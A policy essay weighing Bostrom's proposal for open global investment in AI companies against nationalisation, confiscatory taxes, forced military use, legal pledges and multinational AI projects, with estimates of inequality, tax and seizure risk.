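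Bostrom also hopes that a rival government with a stake in the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. History offers some evidence that excluding a partner can create a competitor. After Congress cut Britain off from atomic research in 1946, Britain built its own nuclear weapons at great expense. But Britain had lost access to the technology, and dividends would not have replaced it. Intelsat gave its member states shares and votes, yet the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival network, and several other countries deployed their own satellites. Bostrom accepts that investment alone would certainly not persuade America's rivals to give up their AI programmes today, and claims only that it might make those programmes smaller or less urgent.

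The remaining reason to make an AI company hard to expropriate is to keep one government from controlling decisive AI alone. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that private ownership creates a "dual veto", because the company can decline to build a dangerous model and the government can forbid it. In a state project, only the government has to agree. Even elected politicians may know little about such a project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

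This is the best of the three reasons for keeping AI companies private, but it supports dispersal only if dispersal deters a seizure. A government that seized the illustrative company anyway would still get half its chips and a full copy of its model. Forethought's concern also applies to whoever finishes first, including a private company that no government could take over.

### Who would be left out

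Bostrom argues that open investment would also be fairer than nationalisation. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and about 74% of its economy from ownership and influence. Bostrom compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly more equal. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

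The comparison depends heavily on the size of the country. When a fraction *p* of people share something equally and everyone else has nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. India and China each have about 17% of the world's people, so a national project in either would have a coefficient of 0.83, which is more equal than open investment. A joint project of the United States and the European Union, with nearly 10%, would be roughly as equal as open investment. The figures are therefore an argument against a purely American project but not against public ownership in general. A newly listed AI company would also have more concentrated ownership than the world's stock markets as a whole, because its founders, staff and early investors would hold so many shares.

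The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to rewarding AI founders and investors at all, arguing that Bostrom's model legitimises an enormous windfall for people who made the world more dangerous. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could tax very high incomes more heavily. This reply addresses the complaint about money better than the complaint about power, since founders who pay more tax can still control the company.

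### The case for taking the companies over

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the US government to take control of AI companies from their founders. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control, and cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that he says would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

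Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French shareholders who received huge payments when France nationalised their companies in the 1980s. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or the oligarchs control such a technology.

*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, explains how the government might expropriate AI companies. When the companies run out of money and ask for help, officials could use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices so low that they nearly amount to confiscation. According to the essay, the Act may not permit outright nationalisation, but Congress could restore the requisition powers that lapsed in 1953, and a threat to add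 judges to the Supreme Court might persuade it to abandon the *Youngstown* ruling against presidential seizures.

Ackerman's premise about danger strongly supports letting a government stop an AI company, but it is a weaker argument for confiscating one. Taking the company without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment, and a court that allowed it would give every later president the same power. The plan would also give the military operational control of the data centres. Ackerman hopes the government would then convert the industry to civilian purposes, but the Pentagon spent early 2026 demanding fewer limits on military AI.

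*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes a gentler version. The government would wait for the companies to fail commercially, then turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their computing as a regulated utility. Schneier and Sanders expect this to reduce duplicate training runs, keep advertising out of the models and open them to democratic oversight. Staff would earn civil-service pay and those who objected could leave, so the laboratories might lose many of the researchers who make them worth rescuing. Several readers doubted that the current administration would run such laboratories for the public good.

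Socialists disagree about nationalising AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers value AI as a way to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that nationalising it would not change this.

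An emergency might also require a quick takeover. If a bankrupt company ran systems that hospitals depended on, or if the government needed a model to defend computer networks, ordering the company to stop would not help, and officials would have to keep the machines running. Spreading the data centres abroad would leave officials with fewer machines, and foreign landlords or host governments might take over the rest.

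### The case against government control

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as public stakes and profit-sharing. The institute, a free-market think tank, sees competition as a way for many companies to try ideas and for customers to find out which ones work. It argues that a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and that politics would influence those decisions. It also warns of damage to free speech, because officials would gain power over a technology people use to communicate.

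Schneier and Sanders read the history differently. They point to public laboratories that made major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. Those examples show that governments can run successful research, but they don't show that a government could run a fast-moving consumer service.

Even a partial stake could make the government a worse regulator. If it owned half of a company, it would bear half the cost of every safety delay it ordered. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier warned in June that a state that profits from AI companies would be tempted to remove rules that reduce their profits.

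R Street prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, which work only if companies have to comply, so its position doesn't imply that companies should put themselves beyond the government's reach. R Street would also have reason to reject one version of Bostrom's model, in which governments would subsidise a single AI company, hinder its competitors and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy them.

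### Could hedging provoke a seizure?

In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. By June, Palantir's Alex Karp said he had spent six months warning other technology leaders that the government would nationalise them (Fortune, 2026). A company that responded to the threat of nationalisation by openly moving its best assets abroad would give its critics evidence that it wanted to escape democratic control.

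Dispersal would lose its benefit if it made the home government even slightly more likely to seize the company's data centres. In the earlier example, dispersal saved a tenth of the company's capacity on average if the home government acted. If the plan raised the yearly chance of seizure from 2% to more than about 2.2%, the company would expect to lose more capacity than if it had not dispersed, even before counting seizures by host governments. The danger of provoking a seizure is greatest while the sites are still under construction.

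### A safety order

Bostrom responds to fears of an uncontrollable company mainly by arguing that the home government would keep its power to regulate and could even halt the development of more advanced models. Whether he is right depends on how the company makes itself hard to seize.

The order that suspended Fable and Mythos in June 2026 took effect worldwide because Anthropic controlled access to the models everywhere. If foreign sites had been able to ignore headquarters, some might have kept running the models. Local managers told by California to shut down a model can't easily tell whether the instruction is a safety measure or the start of a takeover. Requiring three of five foreign key holders to approve a shutdown would not remove the problem, since in the earlier example justified shutdowns still failed about 16% of the time under that rule.

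The company could avoid much of this conflict by letting the home government stop its foreign sites but not use them. A seizure would still give the government only the domestic half of the chips, so the deterrent would remain. The company would give up the chance to run the foreign sites after a seizure, but in the earlier example that chance was worth only 10% of its capacity, less than a small deterrent effect. The government could still threaten to switch off the foreign sites unless the company handed over its keys, but export controls already give it much of that power.

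This arrangement leaves the government able to regulate, but the government still has to regulate well. The executive order of 2 June asked developers only for a voluntary 30-day review before releasing a model. Bostrom also expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials working inside the company. Those officials could respond faster to a danger, but they would also learn what the government would need to know to take over the company.

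### A confiscatory tax

On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders turned the proposal for a public half-share in the big AI companies into a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public should share the wealth because the companies trained their models on the work of millions of people without permission or payment. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars who proposed the underlying tax, says the tax would raise revenue and give the public a voice inside the companies.

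It is unclear whether Bostrom's model would permit such a tax. A rate of 50% is well below the nearly 100% that Bostrom calls confiscatory, but the model also rules out special punitive taxes, and this one would fall on a few companies in one industry. Foreign data centres would do little to hinder it. If a company with 100 million shares had to issue another 100 million to the public fund, the fund would own half of the whole company, including its foreign sites, without the US government having to act abroad.

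Bostrom's legal devices could obstruct an ordinary profit tax more. Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year in the United States before royalties, but a foreign holding company owns its intellectual property and charges it $60 billion a year to use it. At the American corporate rate of 21%, the tax on its American profits would fall from $21 billion to $8.4 billion, unless other tax rules recovered the difference. A structure meant to prevent confiscation can also reduce the taxes that Bostrom wants to preserve. A company that wanted public support for such a structure would have to agree to keep paying those taxes.

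### Forced military use

Bostrom expects a home government to want full access to the best models for national security, and says it can already require companies to fill its orders first. An order to remove a model's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would go further. The company might keep its property and even receive a fair price, but lose its say over how the armed forces use its models.

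Dispersal barely helps to prevent military use of the model, because the armed forces could run it on the domestic chips, which make up half of the illustrative company's capacity. A host government might forbid military work at the site on its soil, but this would only move the work elsewhere.

A foreign-controlled lock on the domestic copies of the weights might prevent such use, but it would also let foreign governments decide what the United States could use for its own defence, which no American government is likely to accept. Courts and limits set by Congress are a more realistic protection against domestic surveillance.

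| Protective measure | Safety order | Tax | Forced military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign site that headquarters controls | Works at every site | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Foreign site that can refuse headquarters | May fail abroad | The parent's shareholders still pay | The government uses domestic chips |
| Foreign site that the home government can stop but not use | Works at every site | No obstacle | The government uses domestic chips |
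| Foreign company that owns the intellectual property | Usually works through the parent | Can reduce the tax on profits | May cause legal delays |
| Foreign lock on weights at home | Works, since the company can still stop its machines | No obstacle | Foreign key holders can refuse |

### Courts, shareholders and pledges

Courts, unlike a key server, can hear evidence about whether an order protects the public or takes over a company. They can uphold a safety rule and still award compensation for a seizure. But they may act very late. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, despite a treaty, after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court did not uphold an award of about $100 million until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land back. An AI company that waited even three years for a ruling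 would get back obsolete chips. Courts are also cautious in national security cases, as the D.C. Circuit's decision against Anthropic showed.

Foreign shareholders can make a seizure harder without weakening safety rules, and their governments may protest on their behalf. Their opposition would weaken, though, if the home government took only the controlling shares and kept paying dividends. Domestic shareholders have an advantage because they can vote in the home country's elections. Altman has suggested a public fund that would own 5% of each leading AI company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A small stake without special voting rights might give the public a reason to want the companies to succeed, but R Street would call it soft nationalisation.

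Congress could also pledge by statute not to seize AI companies. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only through a public vote in both chambers, which would give the company some warning. The pledge would be stronger as a contract, since the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government could owe damages after Congress changed banking rules that officials had promised to apply. The law could require a judge's approval before officials took control of a data centre, while letting regulators halt a dangerous model at once. This would distinguish seizure from regulation more precisely than placing data centres abroad can, provided that the government obeyed the law.

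### A project that several countries own

Governments could instead jointly build and own a frontier AI developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but not enough to compete alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access to the models in return. The project would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, and its managers could act without every government's agreement. It is meant to reduce dependence on the United States and China rather than to protect existing shareholders.

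The project would avoid the main weakness of an American company's foreign sites, because it would have no parent in California that the US government could command. It would still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Any government hosting a core site could also seize it, and having only a few sites would make each one more important. The explainer *Open Global Investment*, which relies partly on its own judgement, rates a CERN-style project as more exposed to government seizure than Bostrom's model but somewhat better at enforcing safety standards.

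Scale is a larger obstacle. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, which cover only part of the world's chips, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, about 7% of the American figure. The blueprint projects the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, while Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in one quarter of 2026. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the project has to match American spending. They hope better methods will make up some of the difference and an ethical mission will attract researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

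Bostrom expects a treaty-based project to take years to set up and to have trouble keeping secrets with staff from many countries. A small group of allies could move faster than the whole world, but would leave more people out. Even if the group's project fell short of the frontier, its members would have engineers, data centres and a usable model if the US government cut off their access to American models, as it did in June 2026.
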